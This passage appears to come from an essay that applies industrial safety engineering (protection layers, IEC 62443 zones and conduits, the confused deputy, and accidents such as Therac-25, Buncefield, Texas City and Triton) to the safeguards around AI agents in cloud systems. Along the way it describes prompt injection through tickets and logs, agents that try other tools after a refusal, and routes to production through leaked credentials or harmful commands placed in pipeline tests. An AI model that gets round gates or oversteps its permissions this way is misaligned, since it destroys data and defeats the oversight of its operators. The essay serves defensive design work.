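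If an analyst does not know how two layers depend on each other, the only safe assumption is that together they are no more reliable than the better one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless evidence supports their independence. They cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A reviewer can still be a useful extra layer behind the gate. If its mistakes are independent of the gaps in the gate's rules, it cuts the remaining losses by about two-thirds.

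### The limit on credit for ordinary control

IEC 61511 lets process engineers claim a risk reduction of at most a factor of 10 for the ordinary control system, according to a podcast by Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), that means a failure probability no lower than 0.1. According to Lundteigen, nobody can argue that such a system is more reliable than the minimum expected of a safety function. If the control system itself caused the problem, engineers can claim no risk reduction for it.

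The restriction also applies to claims about how often the controller fails dangerously. For a system that isn't safety-related, HSE accepts no claim lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every 11 years. Without this limit, a company could claim that its controller almost never fails to justify buying a weaker safety system.

A similar rule for prompts would give them no credit when the agent's own mistake starts the accident, but could give them some when somebody else starts it. For instance, an engineer might ask the agent to delete a database that is still in use, and the prompt might require the agent to check for recent activity first. A company with evidence that this works could claim a risk reduction factor of up to 10. That limit isn't especially harsh, since the written policy in *AgentPolicyForge* reduced forbidden calls by roughly a factor of seven.

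The cap would also stop a company from multiplying the credit by writing more rules. Kenexis describes a limit of two control-system items for each accident scenario and warns that a standby copy of the control system doesn't count as redundancy. Ten rules in one prompt all depend on the same model, and so does a second agent that runs on that model.

Without such a cap, an analyst could make a failing system pass without changing anything in it. With quarterly tests of the gate, the estimate was 0.016 losses a year, which missed the target. If the analyst then gives the prompt a factor of 10, the estimate falls to 0.0016 and the system passes comfortably.

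### How much testing can show

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

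If a safeguard gets through 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.01. Claiming a rate below 0.001 takes 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 0.016, and the testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.01. To have a good chance of passing, a safeguard needs a true failure rate well below the claimed limit. If its true rate is exactly 0.01, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure.

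The same bound applies to the agent's error rate. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 changes is destructive, the company would need 30,000 changes without a destructive one, or about five months at 200 a day. If the company installs a new model in the fourth month, the count starts again. Pan and colleagues likewise treat evidence as expired when the model, the documents it retrieves or its tools change. A new rule set also restarts the count for a gate, but engineers can rerun thousands of recorded requests through the gate in minutes.

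The trials must also resemble real use. Repeating the same dummy deletion a thousand times amounts to one test of the gate's rules. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. A model with no violations in the 130 customer-service runs would have an upper bound of about 2.3% on its violation rate, but only if repeated runs of one task were as informative as new tasks. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be about 11%. The researchers also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could noticeably affect how often some models succeeded, so a test with only one wording may be misleading.

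Failures can also cluster, which makes a record look more informative than it is. Pan and colleagues analysed reports of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling under the usual assumption that these events are independent, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as that assumption allows. After correcting for the extra variation, the researchers couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. An agent's mistakes could cluster in the same way if one wrong inventory entry causes errors all week.

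This arithmetic doesn't work against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Once an attacker finds a request that passes the gate, the gate's failure rate against them is 100%, whatever it was in testing. Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which leading models missed about 12% of requests outside their permitted subject, and about 71% after the testers disguised the requests. A bound based on ordinary traffic would have been too low by a factor of about six. Engineers rate resistance to attack on a separate scale of security levels.

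### Published attempts to put numbers on agents' safeguards

Bensalem and colleagues give the most explicit calculation for a layered agent. For their care robot, they assume a success probability of 0.95 for the layer that checks the plan, 0.90 for the layer that checks conditions and 0.92 for the layer that controls movement. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.787.

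The robot's three layers resemble those in LOPA but combine in the opposite way. In LOPA, the layers protect against the same event, and the accident happens only if all of them fail. Each of the robot's layers handles a different danger, so the system is unsafe if any one of them fails. Adding a layer therefore extends what the system covers but doesn't make up for a weak layer elsewhere. When shared causes make failures overlap, redundant layers protect less often than multiplication suggests, while the robot's three layers are all working at once more often than it suggests.

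The paper accounts for this dependence by giving a lower bound of 0.770 that does not assume the layers are independent, and a figure of 0.857 for a case in which the early checks remove plans that would have caused trouble later. It also shows that if the middle layer drops to 0.75, the lower bound falls to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

The inputs are much less reliable than the arithmetic. The paper calls them illustrative and bases them on published results for other systems. The 0.95 draws on tests of rule-checking tools for web, coding and robot agents. The 0.90 is based on language models that missed 12% of out-of-scope requests, and assumes that a purpose-built checker would do slightly better. For the 0.92, the paper cites robot experiments that reduced violations "substantially". Nobody has measured these three layers working together,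 so the 0.787 shows how to combine such figures but is not evidence about any robot. Taken literally, it would mean something goes wrong in about one task in five.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one formula meant to cover any agent. The formula multiplies the frequency of a threat by its reach, how easy it is to exploit, its severity and how far the damage spreads, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls, *K*. *K* is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. This definition is sensible because a company could in principle measure *K* by running the same scenario with a control on and off.

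The published numbers are less useful. The model gives a *K* of 1.527 and a residual risk of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot, and 1.339 and 966,412 for an agent that processes bank loans. The scores have no units, and the authors describe them as uncalibrated and suitable only for comparison. Even the comparison depends mostly on assumed values for severity and spread, whose product is 2.97 million for the robot and 1.13 million for the bank. Their 5,000 simulations of each case only show how the results vary within the chosen assumptions.

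*K* is the most informative part of the result. It corresponds to the risk reduction factor, which would need to be more than 10 for a SIL 1 function. In the model, the robot's controls reduce the chance of a catastrophe within three-quarters of a second from about 77% to 51%. A plant engineer would give these controls almost no credit, but the seven-digit score makes this easy to miss. The paper also warns against multiplying the effects of overlapping controls and leaves correlations between the other factors to future work.

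Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from how often an agent violates a constraint and how severe the violations are. They rightly keep it out of their overall reliability score, since an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But the safety score can also hide severe violations, because it gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of its tasks would therefore get the same 0.99 as one that destroyed data in 1% of its tasks. LOPA avoids this by giving each serious outcome its own target.

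*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that engineers can't break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody listed. It recommends estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, with the assumptions written down. Broad bands suit the worked example, since the difference between 0.007 and 0.016 losses a year is much smaller than the uncertainty in the 1-in-10,000 error rate behind both figures, but the difference between 0.007 and 0.24 is large enough to matter.

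The calculation treats the agent only as a source of demands and applies the failure rates to the safeguards outside it, so nobody has to analyze the model's internals. The point about unlisted failures is harder to answer. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different tool, whereas a stuck valve doesn't look for another way to let the gas through. The 7.3 demands a year would then include repeated attempts to get past the same gate, and each attempt would be more likely than a random one to find a gap.

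## Zones, conduits and the credentials that connect them

An agent that tries another tool after a refusal behaves more like an intruder than a stuck valve. Industrial plants contain intruders by dividing the plant into zones, so that someone who takes over one zone can't easily reach the next. The method comes from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial control system security that the International Society of Automation (ISA) develops with the IEC.

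### The method, step by step

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the part of the series on design, starts with the "system under consideration". To define it, the plant's owner lists the equipment, draws a perimeter around it and identifies every access point. ISAGCA's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a guide from an industry alliance, adds that any cloud service that performs control functions belongs inside the perimeter.

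The first risk assessment is deliberately crude. The analyst assumes that an attack succeeds and estimates only how bad the consequences would be. AWS makes the same simplification when it advises assuming that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

Next, the owner groups assets with the same security requirements into zones and lists the conduits between them. The standard defines a conduit as a logical grouping of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) describes typical conduits as firewalls or one-way gateways.

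Control systems have to be in different zones from business systems. The standard also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, equipment that connects over an outside network, and temporarily connected devices, such as maintenance laptops. Safety systems should also have their own zone. If the owner can't separate them from the ordinary controls, the entire zone counts as safety-related and needs stricter protection.

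If the crude assessment shows more risk than the owner will tolerate, analysts do a detailed one for each zone and conduit. ISAGCA expects all but the most harmless systems to need this. The analysts list threats and weaknesses, estimate the risk without any countermeasures and set a target security level. They then take existing countermeasures into account and add more until the remaining risk is tolerable. Finally, they document the requirements, and the managers responsible for the plant approve them. ISAGCA's list of threats includes honest mistakes by employees and contractors, so the method can cover an agent that picks the wrong folder as well as one that follows an attacker's instructions.

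Many plants draw their first zones with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels by function. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez et al., 2026) describes the levels for an electricity network. Level 0 is the physical equipment, such as transformers and circuit breakers. Level 1 holds the controllers that operate this equipment, level 2 is the system people use to watch and control it, and level 3 covers scheduling and performance monitoring. Levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business computing. Level 3.5, added after the original model, is a buffer that prevents any direct connection between business and operations.

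ISAGCA's diagram of the levels shows safety systems beside ordinary process control instead of inside it. The separation has to include the computers engineers use to program the safety systems, because the attackers behind the Triton malware reached a plant's safety controllers through one of them. Sain and colleagues' test plant puts its AI system, an "intelligent assistant", in the enterprise zone with the resource-planning software, away from the machines on the shop floor.

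### Security levels are not SILs

The standard describes its four security levels by the kind of attack that a zone or conduit should withstand:

| Level | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violation |
| 2 | Deliberate, with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate, with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
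| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation |

exida's *IEC 62443 Levels, Levels and More Levels*, an article from a certification company, distinguishes three uses of the scale. The target level is what the owner wants for a zone. The capability level describes the security functions that a product includes, and the achieved level is how well the finished zone actually performs. A zone full of level 3 products can still fall short of a level 3 target, for instance because nobody changed the default passwords. Products also have strengths and weaknesses across seven areas, including authentication, control over use and restrictions on data flow, so exida recommends looking at each area separately.

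The security level scale looks like the SIL scale, but an analyst can't use a security level in layer-of-protection calculations. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a manufacturer's documentation, explains that engineers can calculate a SIL from measurable failures, while a security level is a qualitative judgement. According to exida, each step up should ideally make a zone about ten times harder to compromise, but the field has no accepted way to measure this. de Salis, in *CYBER and IEC61511*, also treats cyber attack only qualitatively because precise numbers are lacking. A security level also doesn't control how people build the system. exida notes that a company could, in theory, build a level 4 system with an ad hoc process, though the result might not provide level 4 security.

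Agents fit this scale badly because its levels raise skill, resources and motivation together. An agent that oversteps its authority has no hostile motive, which suggests level 1, but it may be more skilled with the provider's interfaces than most attackers. Someone who plants an instruction in a support ticket needs little skill of their own, because the agent supplies it. A company that sets a low target for a zone because its agent has no hostile motive is therefore probably setting it too low.

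### Zones in a cloud system

The strongest boundary in most cloud systems is the account or project, a container for resources with its own permissions. A role in one account normally has no rights in another unless an administrator grants them. A private network inside an account gives weaker protection against an agent because it controls which machines can exchange traffic, while a request to delete a database goes to the provider's management interface, not across that network.

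Some less obvious parts of the system also need their own zones. Tools that build infrastructure from written descriptions keep a state file, a record of what they have built. The file can contain passwords, and an agent that alters it may cause the tool to delete or rebuild the wrong things. Backups need a separate account to survive the loss of the main one. A build pipeline, the program that tests new code and installs it in production, needs particular care because it combines a powerful credential with code written by other people and now by agents.

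The conduits between these zones are interfaces, access tokens and service roles, which are permissions attached to a program or machine instead of a person. A password for a plant's controller is of little use to someone with no network path to the controller. But a cloud provider's management interface normally accepts requests from anywhere on the internet, so a credential may be all that separates two zones. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a formal model of how authority passes between programs, states the rule for ordinary tokens as "Possession implies usability".

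Any credential that an agent can read is a conduit to everything the credential permits, even if the zone diagram doesn't show it. If the agent in Anthropic's example had found a production key while searching for other tokens, development and production would already have been a single zone for that agent.

However, a provider can tie a credential to a particular machine or network address so that a copy doesn't work elsewhere. This helps if the agent runs somewhere else, but not if it runs on that machine.

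The rule is also too narrow, because an agent that can change the code a pipeline runs can use the pipeline's role without ever seeing its credential. An inventory of conduits should therefore include credentials that the agent can read, those it can obtain by switching roles and those it can get another program to use. An engineer can start on the agent's machine, with the agent's permissions, by searching files, environment variables, code history and state files, and by querying the local address from which cloud machines fetch temporary credentials. The engineer can then check the provider's policies to see what each credential allows.

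The list is likely to grow, because each tool that comes with its own credential adds a conduit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which take actions.

### The confused deputy

The confused-deputy problem, which prompt injection exploits, is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time in the 1970s. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so it had permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named a file in SYSX that held the company's billing records. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did,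 and it overwrote the records.

It is hard to say what check the compiler should have made, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. Hardy, quoted in lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023), attributes the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the user's. *Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy as one that has a privilege the user lacks and exercises it as a consequence of the user's request.

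An outsider who writes a malicious ticket fits the definition. The outsider can't delete the database, but the agent can, and does so because of the ticket. Surapani and colleagues point out that a tool can be both something the agent needs permission to use and a source of untrusted text. An email inbox is one example. Help Net Security adds that attackers who influence logs or measurements can steer an operations agent's decisions without touching the model. A one-way feed from production to an agent therefore stops the agent from writing back through it, but the feed can still carry an instruction that the agent follows elsewhere.

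Hardy's subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented", points to one remedy. A capability is a reference to an object that includes the right to use it. With capabilities, a user would pass the compiler the right to write to the output file, not just its name. The Tymshare user had no such right to the billing file, so the write would have failed. For an agent, the equivalent is a credential that covers only what the current task needs, instead of a standing role.

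Checking the user's rights is not enough, because an engineer who asks an agent to delete test folders may well have the right to delete customer records too. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) says of a hijacked agent, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The same description fits an agent that deletes those records by mistake. Engineers also cannot fix a model the way they could have fixed the compiler, by separating the two kinds of authority in a few lines of code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" and treats prompt injection as a risk that no product can remove completely.

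### Valid messages with wrong commands

Guards on a conduit commonly check a message's sender and format, but a wrong command can pass both checks. Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, give the example of a supplier with remote access to a car factory, where old controllers accept Modbus commands from any sender. An identity check decides whether the supplier gets in, but it can't then tell a request to read a value from a request to change one. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe how the Industroyer malware cut power in Kyiv in 2016 by sending valid, correctly formatted commands to open circuit breakers.

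Medam and Quinelato add a second rule to the conduit, separating reads from writes. That would stop a monitoring account from changing anything, but an account that needs to write could still send the wrong value. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) gives an example in which an operator authorises a setpoint of 80.0 but the system sends 800.0. Das proposes a single-use permission that covers one value on one device and expires within seconds. The last component that can block the command compares it with that permission before anything moves. This comparison would catch any change to the command between approval and execution, but it can't make up for a bad approval. The proposal is one person's draft and has no test results.

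Software for building agents often has the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are allowed. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's standard code carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, because the account number was in the right format. A separate gate with a list of verified accounts blocked the same call.

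In a further test, a language model attacked the gate and received the reason for each refusal. None of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded, but this was a small test by the gate's own developer. An earlier version of the gate compared each payment with a ceiling but let through an amount of "not a number", because computers never treat that special value as greater than anything. Mellafe Zuvic also insists that the list of verified accounts must never come from a model's output, even indirectly, since text that corrupts the call could corrupt the list as well.

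### A small company's zones

Suppose a company that sells booking software keeps staging (a test copy of the service), production, backups and the audit log in one cloud account. Its agent runs on a developer's computer, where a configuration file contains an administrator's key. One command can destroy the live data and every means of recovering it, much as PocketOS lost its backups along with its primary data.

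The company moves staging, production, backups and the audit log into separate accounts and gives the agent its own machine with no person's credentials on it. The build pipeline that installs changes in production goes into the production zone. Five zones have 20 possible directions of traffic between them, and the company permits ten:

| Conduit | Rights | Limit at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to staging, and back | The agent may create, change and delete anything and read the results | The credential works only in the staging account |
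| Production to agent | Production sends copies of logs and measurements, without customer data | The agent holds no production credential |
| Agent to production | The agent may propose a change | A policy gate and then an engineer must approve it before the pipeline applies it |
| Production to backups | Production may add a copy every hour | The backup account refuses changes and deletions for 30 days |
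| Backups to production | Two engineers together may restore a copy | No program holds the credentials |
| Each other zone to the audit log | Each zone may add entries | The log account refuses changes and deletions |

The worst result of a single bad action by the agent then changes as follows:

| Zone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | Lost | Lost, but engineers can rebuild it from code |
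| Production | All data lost for good | A harmful change passes the gate and the engineer and destroys the live data; engineers restore a copy at most an hour old |
| Backups | All copies lost | Existing copies survive, though new ones may contain bad data |
| Audit log | No record of what happened | Existing entries survive, though the agent may add false ones |

The improvement in production depends on somebody noticing a harmful change in time. If a change corrupts records and nobody notices for more than 30 days, every good copy may have expired. The company should therefore set its highest security target for the backup account, and perhaps keep one copy a month for much longer.

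Two small mistakes would undo most of this work. The first is copying a production password into the staging configuration. The agent can read the password there, which creates an eleventh conduit, straight from the agent to the live database. Because the agent controls staging completely, it can reach anything that staging can reach. The second mistake is letting the pipeline test proposed code while it holds the production role. The agent can then put a harmful command in a test, and the command will run before any engineer has approved the change. The pipeline should run those tests in staging and receive the production role only after approval.

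Engineers can test for both mistakes. They send a harmless request along each forbidden route from the agent's machine and from staging, using every credential they find there. They also submit a proposed change whose tests try to send a harmless request to production. All of these requests should fail.

### Thin guidance, exceptions and critical work

The standard gives more guidance on drawing zones than on writing rules for the conduits between them. Medam and Quinelato, who cite earlier work by Jaatun and colleagues on this gap, note that a security level sets a target but doesn't select any rule. In their own method, they trace each rule to a specific threat and name the device that enforces the rule. For the car factory, they started from 37 threats and derived 23 rules, which covered 11 of the 13 security goals in scope. They did this on paper and didn't test the rules on a running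 network, so the exercise doesn't show whether the rules work. A company can still record the threat behind each restriction, so that an engineer who later wants to relax one can see what it was for.

Segmentation also tends to weaken over time. Sain and colleagues note that production machines commonly run for 10 to 15 years or more and eventually fall behind current security standards. Isolating such a machine would protect it but cut off data the plant needs for monitoring and coordination, so engineers open a network path to it. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues report that the strict boundaries of the Purdue model are hard to maintain as equipment connects to the cloud. For example, companies that coordinate thousands of small solar plants and batteries communicate with them over the internet, bypassing the model's levels entirely.

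Cloud systems probably decay faster, since an engineer can create a token in seconds during an outage and forget about it. But they are also easier to audit. Das's draft requires operators to close any raw route around the controlled one or list it as an exception. In a cloud system, a program can help enforce that rule by comparing each day's requests with the list of permitted conduits and reporting any that don't match. This finds only conduits that have been used, so the company still needs to search for unused credentials. Exceptions should expire automatically, like the bypasses on the storage-volume interlock.

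Zoning helps least when the agent has to work inside the critical zone, for example to repair a failing production database. The boundary still protects the backups and the log, but it can't prevent a bad repair. The company can divide production further, perhaps into ten groups of customers with separate databases, and give the agent a credential for one group at a time. One bad action would then affect about a tenth of the customers.

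*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) proposes taking write access away from the agent. The agent diagnoses the problem, then calls a playbook, a fixed workflow that people have reviewed and tested, to make the repair. Only the playbook has permission to write. This is a stricter version of the split between proposing and committing changes, because the agent can choose only among repairs written in advance. It can't handle a fault that nobody foresaw. The playbook can also become a confused deputy if it restarts or restores whatever database the agent names, so it has to check the target against records that the agent can't change.

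Even correct checks on each action can miss harm that builds up over many actions. An agent might restart one server at a time, each for a good reason, until too few are left to run the service. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unsolved problems in controlling agents: limits on such combined effects, and enforcement at the moment of action. The limit of five volume deletions an hour is a simple example of the first, but it works only because deletions are easy to count. The NCSC, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, advises that a system that can't tolerate the risk remaining after such measures may not be a good use for a language model.

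## What industrial accidents show about interlocks and segmentation

Interlocks and zones sometimes fail in industry too, and investigators have described several of these failures in detail. In four well-known cases, a manufacturer removed interlocks, a fuel depot relied on an interlock that could not work, a refinery never installed one, and a plant's network let attackers reach one.

### Therac-25: software in place of hardware

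The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the manufacturer, AECL, chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Hospitals installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

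Two of these accidents, both fatal, happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, when an operator entered X-ray mode by mistake and corrected it to electron mode within eight seconds. The software was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the correction. One part of the program then positioned the equipment for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The first patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, according to later simulations, while another patient's prescription on the same type of machine was 86 rads.

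The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. He traced the trips to unusual editing sequences that triggered the fault. Independent protective circuits had kept the beam off each time, so the fault was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other ways, but accident records rarely offer a closer comparison of the same fault with and without an interlock.

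The interlocks also made the fault easy to overlook. AECL reused Therac-20 routines in a machine without the same protection, and the older machine's safe record was no evidence of how the routines would behave in the new one. Similarly, if an agent has worked behind a policy gate for a year without an accident, its owner can't conclude that the gate is unnecessary without checking which actions the gate refused.

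AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and gave no justification for putting the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. HSE limits the reliability that can be claimed for ordinary control systems to prevent this kind of optimism. After one of the early accidents, AECL blamed a small position switch, changed it and claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude, but the overdoses continued. A Vancouver clinic had added an interlock to its own machine, and AECL called the interlock redundant, though other users disagreed.

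The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) eventually concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. Leveson and Turner explain that the repairs included a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single excessive pulse. An FDA official wrote that he could not be certain every software fault was gone but was confident the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe. But in *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An agent's owner should ask what would still stop a destructive action if every check that depends on a model failed at once.

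### Buncefield: an interlock that could not act

Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, near London, had a gauge that displayed the petrol level and triggered three alarms. The tank also had an independent switch, set higher, that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines whatever the gauge showed. Both failed on 11 December 2005, according to *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulators for major industrial hazards.

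The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was still filling, so none of its alarms sounded. The switch didn't act either, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after six. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, but lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever level between tests. The maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they didn't fit it. Even after the switch passed a test, they could leave the lever in the disabled position, or it could fall there by itself. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below level even if nobody fits the padlock.

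The depot had also tolerated faults for months. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and supervisors often freed it without recording the fault. In 2004, staff had kept using the tank for almost three months although they knew its switch was broken. Another busy tank had operated without a switch for at least nine months. Nobody had ever connected the emergency stop button on the control-room screen. Auditors checked whether safety systems were in place, but not whether staff used them or whether they were effective.

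The tank was designed to have an independent layer of protection. An analyst might have given the switch a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, but the true probability was 1 while the lever was down. A policy gate can fail in the same way if an engineer running a test sets it to record violations without blocking them, then forgets to change it back. Evidence that the gate still works would be a recent case of it refusing a dangerous request in production with its current settings.

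### Texas City: procedures in place of a trip

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. According to the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, they pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. The level gauge covered only the bottom of the tower. Shortly before the explosion, it showed 2.4 metres and falling, when the liquid had reached 48 metres. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid to a stack open to the air. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

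The relief valves worked as designed but did not produce a safe state, because the stack had no flare to burn off the release. The tower had no automatic cut-off to stop the feed when the level rose too high, so even with working instruments, the refinery would have depended on operators to notice the problem and respond correctly. HSE had recommended such a cut-off for this kind of tower after a similar explosion at a Welsh refinery in 1994.

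The CSB cites a ranking of safeguards by reliability from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. Passive measures, such as keeping less hazardous material on site, rank highest, and active devices, such as emergency shutdowns, rank below them. Procedures rank lowest because they need people to make correct decisions every time, even when tired or busy. The operators at Texas City had been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row.

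The written procedure had long since stopped matching the work, although BP may have been right when it said after the accident that following the procedures would have prevented it. The procedure told operators to fill the tower to the middle of the gauge's range. In 15 of 19 startups over five years, including the last, they filled it above that range, mainly because too little liquid could damage the furnace. Managers let them mark steps as "not applicable" and still certified the procedure every year as up to date.

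A prompt can become outdated in the same way. If it forbids restarting servers during the day but engineers regularly ask for daytime restarts, the agent has to guess when the rule still applies.

Extra alarms don't necessarily solve the problem. Chemistry World's *BP-Husky Toledo refinery* reports that more than 3,700 alarms went off in the 12 hours before a fire killed two workers at another US refinery in 2022. The alarms distracted the operators and delayed their response to critical ones. The owner of an agent needs to know which irreversible losses are prevented only by the agent following an instruction or a person noticing an alert.

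### Triton: a safety system within reach

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and installed malware, later named Triton. During the attack, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, as a fail-safe design should. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the malware. Nobody was hurt, but a safety controller that attackers can reprogram might fail to respond in a real emergency.

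The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed changes. Like the lever at Buncefield, the switch gave no protection in the wrong position. A policy gate would have the same weakness if the agent, or someone who had taken over its machine, could change the gate's rules or turn the gate off. The attack also supports the advice to put safety systems in their own zone, although one case can't show how often such a zone keeps intruders out.

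### The rule that nobody wrote

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) sorts 34 incidents involving control systems by the stage at which the primary cause arose. The percentages in the table come from a trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The last column adds a comparable fault in a policy gate.

| Stage | Share of incidents | Comparable fault in a policy gate |
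|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | No rule covers the harmful action |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | Engineers give the agent a new tool without updating the rules |
| Design and implementation | 15% | A rule contains a bug, such as accepting "not a number" as a payment amount |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | Someone leaves the gate recording violations without blocking them |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | The gate covers only one of two routes to the database |

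So in about two-thirds of the incidents, the primary cause was there before the system entered service. A specification error can be hard to spot because the equipment works exactly as specified. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, in *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The designers had wanted to know whether water was available, but they had specified a pressure measurement.

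Leveson and Turner similarly concluded that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the software requirements, such as omissions and conditions that nobody had planned for. They considered the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors contributed to the accidents.

The most likely gap in a policy gate is therefore a missing rule. For example, a company might forbid its agent to delete servers but allow it to change how many are running. If no rule sets a minimum, the agent can reduce the number to zero and take the service offline without deleting any. A gate that refuses every action without a matching permission would catch many omissions, though staff would soon complain about the refusals. It wouldn't catch this one, because the company deliberately gave the agent permission to change the number of running servers.

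Engineers can find missing rules by listing outcomes the company can't accept, such as customers being unable to reach the service, and working out which permitted actions could cause each one. Tests of the existing rules can't reveal these gaps. It helps to involve someone who didn't write the rules. The second row of the table is a reason to repeat the exercise whenever the agent gets a new tool.

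The ranking in HSE's study is more useful than the exact percentages. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, which they probably weren't, the true share of specification errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, although HSE maintained in 2003 that its findings were still valid.

Choosing one primary cause is also partly a matter of judgement. An investigator could blame the Texas City accident on the missing cut-off, the closed outlet or the faulty gauge, which belong to different stages. With hindsight, a missing requirement can seem to be the cause of almost any accident.

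### The trips that nobody counts

Accident investigations can't show how often interlocks work, because they begin only after a failure. Suppose a group of plants has 1,000 emergencies and its interlocks stop 990 of them. Investigators will examine ten accidents and find a failed interlock in each. They would find the same thing if there had been ten emergencies and the interlocks had failed every time.

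A few records partly fill this gap. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 were successful trips, though Leveson and Turner give no total from which to calculate a rate. The Texas City data are better because the control computers recorded all 19 startups. The liquid level passed the high alarm 65 times and spent more than 50 hours above it. Only one startup stayed within both the level gauge's range and the pressure alarm limit.

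An automatic trip at the top of the gauge's range would have had to act in 15 startups, about three a year. That is well above the limit of one a year for using probability of failure on demand. The refinery had no such trip, but 14 of the 15 startups ended without an explosion, which may help explain why nobody investigated those 14.

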